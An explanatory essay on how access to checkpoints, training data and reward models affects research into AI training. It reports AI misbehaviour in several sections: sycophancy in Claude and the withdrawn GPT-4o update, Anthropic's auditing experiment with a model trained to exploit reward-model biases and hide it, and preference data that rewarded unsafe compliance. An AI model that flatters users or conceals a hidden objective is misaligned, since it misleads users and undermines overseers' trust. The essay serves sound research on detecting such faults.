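Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) is an Anthropic study of its causes, but outsiders could have done much of the work. One experiment used assistants that anyone could query. When a user challenged a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Another used 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then predicted the annotators' choices from these labels with 71.3% accuracy, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

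Any single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest features. The annotators also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

The remaining experiments required the private reward model used to train Claude 2. Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against it with best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and found that some forms of sycophancy increased while others decreased. When they modified the reward model's input so that the user explicitly asked for the truth, best-of-n sampling produced more truthful answers. The reward model could evidently distinguish truthful answers from untruthful ones to some extent, but in ordinary use it sometimes scored untruthful ones higher.

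Outsiders have since re-examined the public part of this evidence. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analysed Anthropic's data and two other preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Annotators' preferred answers were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. This weakens the idea that training on human preferences encourages flattery in all cases.

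Other researchers have used open checkpoints to look for the training stage at which sycophancy appears. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests on three open model families. The tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's stated opinion, or protected a user's self-image when giving advice.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference tuning | Final |
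|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agreeing with an opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Protecting self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
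| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference tuning raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after SFT. The largest increase after SFT was in Olmo 3's agreement with opinions, and it occurred during the reinforcement learning that followed DPO.

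Yang and colleagues conclude that preference tuning is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. This is convincing for the models they tested. But all three families used DPO or a similar method for preference tuning, so none was trained against a separate reward model at that stage. Anthropic did train Claude 2 against one. To test whether the conclusion holds for Claude 2, outsiders would need that reward model and Claude 2's SFT checkpoint.

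### OpenAI's April 2025 update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had decided that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began rolling the update back.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals with different weights. The update had added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but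 that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small shift in the weights can change which answer wins. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.84 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.60, and it wins whenever user feedback has more than about 36% of the weight. OpenAI did not disclose the real weights or how many signals it used, and it published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update.

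An outsider with all the signals and their weights could have run two useful checks before the launch. The first was to write pairs of honest and flattering answers to the same prompts and score them under the old and new combinations. If the flattering answers won more often under the new one, that would have been a warning. The second was best-of-n sampling, which meant generating several answers to each prompt with the existing GPT-4o, picking the one the new combination scored highest, and measuring how sycophantic the chosen answers were. Sharma and colleagues had already used this method on Claude 2's reward model and published their test questions 18 months earlier.

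There are good reasons to doubt that outsiders would have caught the sycophancy. OpenAI had access to everything and missed it. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process and released the update anyway. Outsiders would also have needed to pick sycophancy out of many possible faults to test for, and to finish before the launch. Even then, the result might have been ambiguous, since optimising against Claude 2's reward model had increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. OpenAI also reported that memory made the problem worse in some cases, which testing on single prompts would not have revealed.

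Outsiders might still have raised a more general objection to the new signal. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, calling it "risky" to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Lowe also took OpenAI's account to mean that it had never used such data as a reward before. The company's posts leave this unclear, since the earlier one describes user ratings as a normal part of how it trains its models.

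Access to the reward signals would have been more useful afterwards, for testing OpenAI's explanation. A researcher could have checked whether the thumbs-up signal favoured flattery, and by how much. This would not prove the signal caused the change in GPT-4o, because OpenAI had altered several things at once. The clearest test would be to train the model twice from the same checkpoint, once with the new signal and once without it.

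## What outsiders cannot learn about training without checkpoints and data

Outsiders can find out what caused a behaviour in a fully open model by training it twice from the same checkpoint and changing one thing between the runs. They have only the finished assistant for ChatGPT or Claude, so they can't learn when a behaviour began, which training stage caused it or which examples led to it.

### Research on closed models is mostly prompting

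A survey from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) shows that research on closed models is narrow. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) looked at highly cited papers that named GPT-4 or Claude 3 in the title or abstract. All 129 papers that used the models relied on prompting. A separate search found eight papers that fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 through the company's interface. That service accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data and reported only losses and accuracy, so researchers could not see what had changed inside the model.

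Among papers that named one of eight open-weight families, such as GPT-2, Llama 2 or Qwen, Miller and colleagues found 258 that needed the weights. About 67% of these fine-tuned a model and 27% examined its internals. These shares can't be compared directly with the figures for closed models, because the survey left out papers that only prompted an open model. It didn't filter the closed-model papers this way, so its finding that all 129 relied on prompting is solid for the period it covers, which stops at 2024.

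None of the eight families came with open pretraining data, so the survey can't show what access to data adds to access to weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question by sorting scientific claims by the access they require. A closed model is enough to prove that something is possible, such as a language model solving a certain kind of problem. But it is a poor basis for claims about future behaviour, because companies update and retire their models. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the spring of 2023, their accuracy at recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60%. Downloaded weights avoid this problem because they don't change, but researchers may also need the training data or code to explain a behaviour by the model's internal mechanisms.

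### When a behaviour appears, and at which stage

A series of checkpoints lets researchers find out when a model learned an ability. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues compared how long Pythia models took to learn word forms and to settle on word meanings. For word forms, they measured whether a model gave "books" a higher probability than "book" after "I love", and found that the models began to learn these within about 100 million tokens. For meanings, they measured how closely a word's internal representation resembled its final one. The resemblance began to rise only after well over a billion tokens and levelled off after about 100 billion. In Olmo 3, word forms also settled first, after 10 to 100 billion tokens, and meanings settled after about 2 trillion. The finished models have both abilities but do not show which they learned first.

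Researchers can use stage checkpoints to answer a coarser question. Liu and colleagues studied cooperation in seven model families, including Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and DeepSeekMath. They used a base model, an SFT model and an "aligned" model from each family, the last of which had gone through preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Copies of each checkpoint played seven games against one another for 200 rounds. In most of the games, a player could gain by not cooperating while others did. In one, everyone benefits if at least one player volunteers, but volunteers receive less than players who don't volunteer. The players could see either the last two rounds or the last 40.

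In the six games that offered a choice between two actions, the longer history reduced cooperation by an average of about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 in the SFT models and 11 in the aligned models. Most popular open-weight developers publish only the base and aligned models. A researcher who had only those would see the drop grow from 1 point to 11 and might well attribute the increase to preference tuning. The SFT checkpoints show that most of the increase had happened by the end of SFT and that later training added only about 3 points.

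With 40 rounds visible and a volunteering cost of one-eighth of the benefit, the base models also volunteered more often (80.6% of the time) than the SFT models (51.9%) or the aligned models (46.0%). This gap may exist because the base models followed the games poorly, rather than because SFT makes models selfish. In a game in which players pay to benefit others, the base models' average cooperation stayed between 52.9% and 54.3% however large the benefit was. A model that partly ignored the rules would produce similar numbers. The SFT data also differed across the seven families, and outsiders can't tell from the checkpoints alone which examples mattered.

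Two training stages can also change a model in opposite directions. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ranks the values of Olmo 3 7B Instruct after different stages of its later training. Values related to safety rose during SFT and fell during DPO. A test of the final assistant would show only the net effect, so a developer who wanted to improve the model would not know which stage to change. Values are hard to measure because a model that refuses more often can appear to hold different ones. The researchers wrote a new test to reduce this problem.

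### Tracing a behaviour to preference data

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri (2026) traced one such loss of safety to its source. Researchers at the company, which studies the internals of AI models, noticed that the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B refused a certain type of harmful request, but the DPO checkpoint often complied. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

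They searched for the cause by comparing two kinds of change inside the SFT checkpoint. Let $a(x,y)$ be the model's average internal activity, a long list of numbers, as it processes prompt $x$ and answer $y$. For prompts on which the two checkpoints behaved differently, the direction of the change in behaviour is

$$b = \text{average of } \left[a(x, y_{\text{DPO}}) - a(x, y_{\text{SFT}})\right]$$

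where $y_{\text{DPO}}$ and $y_{\text{SFT}}$ are the two checkpoints' answers. Each preference pair in the training data has a direction of its own, from the losing answer $l$ to the winning answer $w$:

$$d = a(x, w) - a(x, l)$$

The score of a pair is the cosine of the angle between $b$ and $d$. It is 1 if the pair pushes the model in exactly the direction it moved, 0 if the two directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The highest-scoring pairs, at about 0.59, were obviously faulty because the winning answer complied with an objectionable request and the losing answer refused.

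A high score shows only a resemblance, so Xiao and Aranguri changed the data and ran DPO again from the SFT checkpoint. They compared each resulting model with one retrained on the original data, using 100 answers to each of 120 prompts.

| Change to the 378,000 preference pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the winner and loser in those pairs | 78% |
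| Leave out data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

This is strong evidence that the model learned the behaviour from the preference data. The last row is weaker evidence about individual pairs, because that test also removed whatever else those four models contributed. Swapping the labels slightly lowered the model's mathematics score, but removing the pairs did not. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing time, so a small university group could use the method if a developer has published both checkpoints and the data.

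Preference data can also help researchers predict what training will change. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, another Goodfire project, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the SFT examples in Dolci, the data that Ai2 used for the later training of Olmo 3. They then compared the winning and losing answers in Dolci's preference data using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can often name, such as refusing or using a particular style of formatting. If a feature is more common in the winning answers, DPO should strengthen it.

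Bhalla and colleagues then ran DPO and checked their predictions. Across groups of features, the predictions accounted for most of the variation in what changed, with an R² of 0.9 (1 is a perfect fit). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, at 0.58, probably in part because one kind of prompt often makes up only about 0.1% of the data. They also found preference pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model was less safe after DPO than before.

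In an article on Goodfire's work, Ai2 (2026) adds that the method revealed a change nobody would have thought to test for. DPO had made the model more willing to write fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond. Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, says in the article that "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect. Ai2 has an interest in promoting open models, but the retraining experiments support Bergen's point.

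Even with the data, it is not easy to trace what a model learned from it, because a topic can appear often in the data without having much effect on the model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports that in a check of 3,000 examples from an OLMo model's SFT and DPO data, between 1.7% and 3.7% concerned politics, but a method for detecting what fine-tuning had changed in the weights found nothing related to politics. Mathematics made up 4.8% of the SFT examples and 7.7% of the DPO examples, but the model solved only 8.5% of a standard set of grade-school problems.

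Removing suspicious examples can also work poorly. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a test with 25,000 SFT examples, in which researchers removed those most likely to have taught an unwanted behaviour and retrained from an OLMo checkpoint. As the title indicates, this worked less well than they had hoped, so Xiao and Aranguri's success with one behaviour in one DPO dataset may not be typical. But in both cases the researchers could test their explanation because they had a checkpoint to retrain from.

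### Why data alone can't replace a checkpoint

If a developer published its data and training code but no checkpoints, a well-funded outsider could in principle train a copy of the model, but the copy would be a poor substitute for the original in some safety research. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that models pretrained separately on the same data fail safety tests on different prompts, even after the same safety training.

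One study measured how often each of 150 small models failed on each prompt, then calculated how strongly those failure rates correlated between pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.984 for models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models from separate runs on different data. Sharing a run therefore mattered much more than sharing data. Even repeating a run with the same initial weights and data order produced a model that matched the original little better than models from other runs on that data did.

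The data had more influence on how often a model failed overall, accounting for about 49% of the variation between models, although the estimate is imprecise (95% interval 12% to 70%). Researchers could therefore use retrained copies to study whether different data makes models safer in general. To learn which requests a particular assistant fails to refuse, they would have to test that assistant or a checkpoint from the same run.

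### Anthropic's auditing experiment

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested how much access an auditor needs to find out what a model has learned to pursue. Anthropic deliberately gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents that attributed 52 biases to reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even when chocolate is out of place. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just the 47 behaviors it was trained on.

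Four teams who knew nothing about this training looked for the problem. Three received the weights and samples of the training data. The samples included 4.5 million pretraining texts, about 450 of them the invented documents, and about 70,000 examples from supervised fine-tuning and 10,000 from reinforcement learning. The fourth team could only send the model prompts.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the hidden objective |
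|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Prompting only | More than 70 | No |

The three successful teams all found the invented documents in the pretraining sample. Team 1, a single researcher using a sparse autoencoder, needed 90 minutes. Team 3 had access to the weights but never used it. It prompted the model until the answers mentioned reward models and a study from Oxford, then searched the data for those terms. In this case the data was evidently more useful than the weights.

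Team 4 noticed many odd behaviours but identified fewer than 15% of those caused by the hidden objective. The team could not rule out that Anthropic had directly trained the model to show each behaviour. With the training data, it could have ruled this out in many cases, because the data contained no examples of some of the behaviours.

Four teams and one model are too few to estimate what access is worth in general. If exactly one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, the chance that it would be team 4 was one in four. That team also consisted of researchers from outside Anthropic, and the teams varied in size and experience. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made the task unrealistically easy for teams with data, because some of the documents stated the key facts outright. They had also trained the model to keep its secret, which made prompting less effective.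 Ordinary training faults are probably spread more thinly through the data, and the model may not hide them.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the success of interpretability tools depends on how researchers trained the hidden trait into the test model. Regenerating the training data by a different process made the trait harder to detect. So another team could repeat Anthropic's experiment with a slightly different model and get different results.

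The experiment also offers little support for publishing checkpoints, because no successful team relied on comparing stages of training. Marks and colleagues briefly tried such a comparison afterwards and found it ineffective for this task, but they did not study it closely enough to be confident.

### Random rewards and the Qwen models

In 2025 many researchers studied reinforcement learning on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which were good at mathematics and free to download. Alibaba had not published the models' training data, and this led to an unusual dispute in the field.

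In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding answers at random still raised it by 21.4 points.

Random rewards should teach a model nothing. The algorithm, GRPO, generates several answers to a problem and calculates an advantage $A$ for each, which depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. If the rewards are random, $A$ is unrelated to the answer $y$, and the average push on the policy is

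$$\mathbb{E}\left[A\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = 0$$

Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change the policy. They argued that clipping favours whatever the model already tends to write. For Qwen, this included reasoning in the style of computer code, which often led to correct answers.

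In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen's pretraining data included benchmark problems. They couldn't inspect the data, so they gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. They compared the results on MATH-500 with those on a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen2.5 models.

| Test | Model | Reproduced the rest of the problem exactly | Gave the correct answer anyway |
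|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Completing more than half the problems word for word is very hard to explain unless the model had trained on them. Wu and colleagues then wrote a program to generate new arithmetic problems and repeated the reinforcement learning on those. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain.

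They also found that part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from how researchers had measured the models' starting scores. Qwen's base models did much worse when researchers put each problem into the chat format used for assistants. Training helped the models adapt to the format, which looked like an improvement in mathematics. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a related concern that the models' starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, did not match official or standardised results.

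*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination was the main cause. It argues that its training problems were clean because they came from datasets absent from the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This is weak evidence, since a list of sources doesn't show exactly what the data contained, and the model could have memorised the test even if the training problems were clean. The paper's more interesting argument is that stronger models benefit from random rewards because they make fewer mistakes for those rewards to reinforce.

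Fully open models allowed a more direct test. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran reinforcement learning from many checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, using newly generated arithmetic problems. An early checkpoint, from 34 billion tokens into pretraining, hardly improved with either correct or random rewards. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, but random rewards added only 4.3. After just 5 billion tokens of midtraining, which uses more task-focused text, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%.

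Random rewards can work even when the test is uncontaminated, since the model could not have memorised problems that a program had just generated. To test whether the later checkpoint gained more only because it wrote better answers, Mao and colleagues trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first midtraining checkpoint on the same answers with the same random rewards. The midtraining checkpoint still gained more (4.5 points against 0.6 with one set of answers, and 13.7 against 2.9 with the other), so the difference came from something the model had learned early in midtraining. Researchers could locate this change because Ai2 had published checkpoints from before and after it, and they can look for its cause in the midtraining data, but they can do neither for Qwen2.5.

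The gains were erratic, however. Four of the eight runs from the first midtraining checkpoint produced most of the improvement. Across twelve midtraining checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the average gain exceeded 10 points at only three. Earlier studies had found that random rewards did little for OLMo 2 or made it worse, and the choice of checkpoint may partly explain this.

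*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, treats the cause of Qwen's gains as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It also notes that the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on a mathematics competition held in 2025, as expected if contamination had caused them. The evidence that Qwen2.5 had memorised much of MATH-500 is convincing, and conclusions about reinforcement learning that rest on testing that model on MATH-500 are unreliable. Nobody outside Alibaba can say how many of the 21.4 points came from memorised problems and how many from other mathematical training. If Alibaba had published the data, researchers could have searched it for the test problems before building on the results.

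### Limits of checkpoints as evidence

A checkpoint from the middle of a run differs from a finished model trained on less text. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, as a run nears its end, and this tends to improve the model. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) warns that intermediate checkpoints may perform poorly because this process is incomplete. If a checkpoint scores 40% on a test after 200 billion tokens and the final model scores 50% after a trillion, some of the 10-point difference may come from the lower learning rate rather than the additional text. Stage checkpoints are less affected because they normally come from the end of a learning-rate schedule.

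Qi and colleagues trained more than 100 models from scratch, with up to 4 billion parameters, and completed the training schedule for each. This let them change one stage while keeping the others fixed, which nobody can do with the checkpoints from a single run. One of their 1-billion-parameter models solved 6.0% of a set of grade-school math problems after supervised fine-tuning. When they added a stage with 42 billion tokens of mathematical text and 8 billion of general text before the same fine-tuning, it solved 21.0%. This shows how much an undisclosed middle stage can affect the apparent gains from later training.

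Model size also limits what the studies above can show. Most used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, while leading commercial assistants are probably much larger and go through far more reinforcement learning. Conclusions can change even between small models. After 80 billion tokens of pretraining and the same later stages, Qi and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher in mathematics than their 4-billion-parameter one (12.1% against 11.3%). After 160 billion tokens, the larger model was well ahead (22.0% against 12.8%). Researchers who had stopped at 80 billion would have concluded that size made no difference. Faults in Olmo's preference data are therefore a good reason to look for similar ones in the data behind ChatGPT or Claude, but not evidence that those assistants learned the same behaviour.

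## Openness standards, disclosure laws and private access for researchers

To check whether ChatGPT or Claude shares a fault found in Olmo's training data, researchers would need files that OpenAI and Anthropic keep private. Openness standards could encourage companies to publish such files, and laws could require it. A company can also keep the files private but let a few researchers examine them under its supervision. Standards and laws have so far done little to get reward models published, while this kind of private access grew quickly in the autumn of 2026.

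### How openness standards count reward models and checkpoints

The best-known standard is the Open Source AI Definition 1.0 from the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that also decides which software licences count as open source. Developers who want to call a system open source must release its parameters, the complete training code and a detailed description of the training data. Under the definition, the parameters "might include checkpoints from key intermediate stages of training", so checkpoints are optional. Developers must describe their labelling procedures, and a thorough description would cover much of the annotator instructions. They don't have to release data they can't share.

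*The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), from the Linux Foundation's LF AI & Data, is stricter. It sorts releases into three classes. For the lowest, developers need to release little more than the final weights, the architecture and some documentation. For the highest, called "Open Science Model", they must also release the data from every training stage, including alignment, along with checkpoints, optimiser states and log files from "key intermediate stages". The specification doesn't define "key", so a developer could comply by releasing three checkpoints from the ends of training stages or a thousand from within a training run. The reward model is not among the specification's 17 components.

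Liesenfeld and Dingemanse graded 40 text generators on 14 features, marking each feature as open, partly open or closed. The "RL weights" column is easy to misread because it refers to the weights of the assistant after instruction tuning, so a good mark there does not show whether a reward model was released. BloomZ, an open model from the BigScience research project, earned a good mark although its developers had tuned it on example tasks and never used a reward model. The European Open Source AI Index, which grew out of this work, gives the column the clearer name "End User Model Weights".

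Two other indexes give companies or models a score out of 100. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* covers weights, data and methods. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers what companies disclose about their models, from training data to effects on society.

| Standard or index | Intermediate checkpoints | Preference data | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | Optional; given as an example | Description required, including labelling procedures | Not named |
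| Model Openness Framework, top class | Required, with optimiser states and logs | Required | Not named |
| Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) | No column | "RL data" column | No column; "RL weights" means the tuned assistant |
| European Open Source AI Index (August 2026) | No column | Part of "End User Model Data" | No column |
| Artificial Analysis Openness Index | No item | Part of post-training data, which makes up half of the data score | No item |
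| Foundation Model Transparency Index (2025) | No indicator | Indicators on the sources of human-generated data and the instructions to those who produce it | No indicator |

None of the six names the reward model. The Columbia Convening's 2024 framework lists reward model weights as a separate artefact, but it describes the parts of an AI system and doesn't grade releases. Developers therefore get no credit for the most unusual files they publish. For example, NVIDIA's 235-billion-parameter reward model for Nemotron 3 Super adds nothing to the company's score on the Artificial Analysis index.

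Publishing preference data raises a developer's score on that index, but not by much. The index has six components worth 3 points each, for a total of 18. Two of them, access to data and the data's licence, are averages of separate scores for pretraining and post-training. A developer that published everything except its post-training data would lose 1.5 points on each, leaving 15 out of 18, or 83 out of 100. A developer that published all its data but no reward model or intermediate checkpoint could still score 100 under the published scoring table.

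One reasonable defence of leaving reward models out is that anyone with the data, code and starting checkpoint can train another. Training Ai2's reward model for Tülu 3 took only 72 GPU-hours. The copy might also be quite close to the original, since Chang and colleagues found that models from the same pretraining run fail on much the same prompts. However, they tested assistants, not reward models. A release in the top class of the Model Openness Framework would probably contain everything needed to rebuild a small reward model.

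The defence is weaker for large generative reward models, because few outsiders can afford to retrain them. It also fails wherever a standard accepts a description of the data instead of the data itself. For example, a developer could meet the Open Source AI Definition without releasing the reward model, the comparisons used to train it or the SFT checkpoint it started from.

### What transparency scores show

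*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Among companies with open flagship models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but the more influential DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

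The 17-point fall exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, partly because Wan and colleagues replaced many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Every company in the index submitted its own report in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its total score rose over the longer term. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5.

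The indicators closest to this subject cover whether a company discloses all its training stages and whether it explains the objective of each. A company could satisfy the second by stating that it trained the assistant to earn high scores from a model of human preferences, without publishing that model. IBM's score of 95 is therefore good evidence that it documents its models well, but not that it publishes reward models.

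More recent evidence covers pretraining only. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, applied 24 of the 2025 index's indicators to 41 model releases from 17 families. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next, disclosure fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. DeepSeek scored 6 out of 24 for its first three releases, then 5, 4 and 3. Llama fell from 10 to 6, then rose to 8.

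A stable score can also hide changes. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but Olmo 3 gained credit on three indicators, including the hardware used, and lost it on three others, including the amount of computing used in the final run. Lost credit means the later release's documents didn't meet the requirement, though Ai2 may not have withdrawn anything. Islam and Zaman used ChatGPT for a first pass through the documents and checked every entry themselves afterward.

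They deliberately excluded preference tuning, so their results can't show whether developers now disclose less about it. The results do show that a developer's past openness doesn't reliably predict how open its next release will be. A researcher who plans a project around a model family's published checkpoints or reward models can't count on getting the same kinds of files for the next version.

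### What disclosure laws require

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives developers of general-purpose models two main disclosure duties, which are to keep technical documentation that regulators can request and to publish a summary of the content used for training. The documentation must explain the training methods, the main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". A full explanation would describe the reward signal, but the developer gives it to the regulator, not the public. Neither duty requires a developer to hand over a reward model's weights or a series of checkpoints.

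The public summary covers data from post-training as well as pretraining, according to the European Commission's 2025 template. It describes the data in broad categories and lists the main sources. Researchers might learn from it that a developer bought human comparisons, but they couldn't read the comparisons.

The Act's open-source exemption works against disclosure in one respect. Developers who publish a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence don't have to keep the technical documentation, though they must still publish the summary of training content. In February 2024, when the exemption was still a draft, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse called it potentially "alarming" because a developer could release a system's weights, the hardest part to interpret, without having to document how it made them. The final text kept this basic arrangement.

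The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. The usual estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. A model with 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens would take about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, roughly a ninth of the threshold. Most of the fully open models that researchers use for studies of training are no larger than this. Their developers publish far more than the law asks, while a developer of the same size that released only final weights could claim the same exemption.

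The Act does let the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. This power could matter more than the disclosure duties. Lawyers could argue over whether "the model" includes its earlier checkpoints or the reward model used to train it. Even a broad reading would help only the experts the Commission appointed.

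California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. Developers must give the datasets' sources or owners and state whether they bought or licensed the datasets, whether the datasets contain personal information or copyrighted work, and whether they used synthetic data. The law's definition of training includes fine-tuning, so the summary should cover preference data. Developers don't have to publish the data itself, and the law doesn't mention reward models or checkpoints.

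Disclosure rules may lead companies to publish more about how their models are used before they lead to more disclosure about training. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than others, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. Companies that already disclose more may be more willing to sign, so the code may not have caused the higher scores.

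### The idea of structured access

Neither standards nor laws give researchers access to closed companies' files, so many researchers have asked for private access. Structured access lets people use a system while limiting what they can do with it or copy from it. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examined what researchers would need from structured access, based on a review of 66 papers on AI safety and interviews with 12 researchers.

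Bucknall and Trager sorted access into five categories: sampling a model's answers, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and getting supporting material such as training data and checkpoints, which they call "training snapshots". They did not list reward models, although they mention that developers use auxiliary models to estimate rewards. The first three categories would easily apply to a reward model. Sampling, for instance, would mean submitting prompts and answers and getting back scores, as Lambert proposed the same year.

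Of the 37 safety papers by researchers at AI companies, 26 used only models to which the researchers had internal access. Of the 18 by academics, one used only such models, ten used open models, five used a company's interface and two combined several kinds of access. The sample consisted of papers by five AI organisations and papers that cited them, so it probably overstates the share of safety research done inside companies.

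Seven interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said access had determined which projects they pursued. Eight complained about missing information. One studied how preference tuning changes behaviours that it doesn't directly train, and said that without the training data it was hard to tell whether a worrying behaviour was a surprising generalisation or "just something from the data". Bucknall and Trager also describe an author who attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the developer hadn't trained it that way.

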